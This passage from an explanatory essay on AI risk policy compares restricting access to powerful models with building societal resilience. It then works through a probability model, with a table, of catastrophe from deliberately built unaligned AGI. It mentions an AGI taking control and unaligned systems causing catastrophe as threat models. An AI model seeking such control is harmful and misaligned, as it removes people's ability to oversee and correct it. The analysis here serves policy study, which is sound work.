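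Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think that trying to limit access is futile and that societies should become more resilient instead. If the knowledge and hardware will spread anyway, restrictions can only delay dangerous users, while depriving defenders of good tools and concentrating power in a few companies. Resilience measures include faster software repairs, better detection of new diseases and stockpiles of protective equipment, which help whether an attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or none at all.

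The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

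Resilience works best against threats that people can survive and learn from. A society that loses some hospitals' records can improve its defences before the next attack, but it may not get a second chance after an AGI takes control. Restriction is fragile because one leaked model can undo years of enforcement. The two policies support each other, because delaying the spread of AGI gives defenders more time, and better defences make each failure of the restrictions less harmful.

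### When a build leads to a catastrophe

Let c be the chance that a deliberately built unaligned AGI causes a catastrophe despite everyone else's defences. If the outcomes of different builds are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p × c)^N

This equals the chance of a build only if c is 1. N should also include only actors who become capable before an earlier AGI, a government or a catastrophe stops further building. The table uses 3,000 capable actors with a p of 0.1%.

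| What happens after a build | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Every build causes a catastrophe | 95% |
| Each build has its own 10% chance of causing one | 26% |
| There is a 10% chance that defences fail against every build, and otherwise they always work | 9.5% |
| Every build causes a catastrophe, but nobody can build after the first 50 actors | 4.9% |

The original formula therefore gives the risk of catastrophe only under two demanding conditions. First, the first AGI must leave later actors free to build, or N must already be large when it appears. Second, one unaligned AGI must be enough to cause a catastrophe in a world that contains many aligned ones. The second condition is most plausible if some catastrophic attack requires a fixed level of ability and has no workable defence.

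If defences are imperfect but useful, the risk depends on both the number of actors, N, and the chance that a harmful AGI causes a catastrophe despite the defences, c. While the total risk is small, halving c reduces it about as much as halving N. As N grows, a catastrophe can still become likely unless c falls about as quickly as N rises. If even one route to catastrophe has no defence, c can stay close to 1 however powerful the aligned AGIs become. They can then reduce the risk only by preventing the new AGI from being built or stopping it before it acts.
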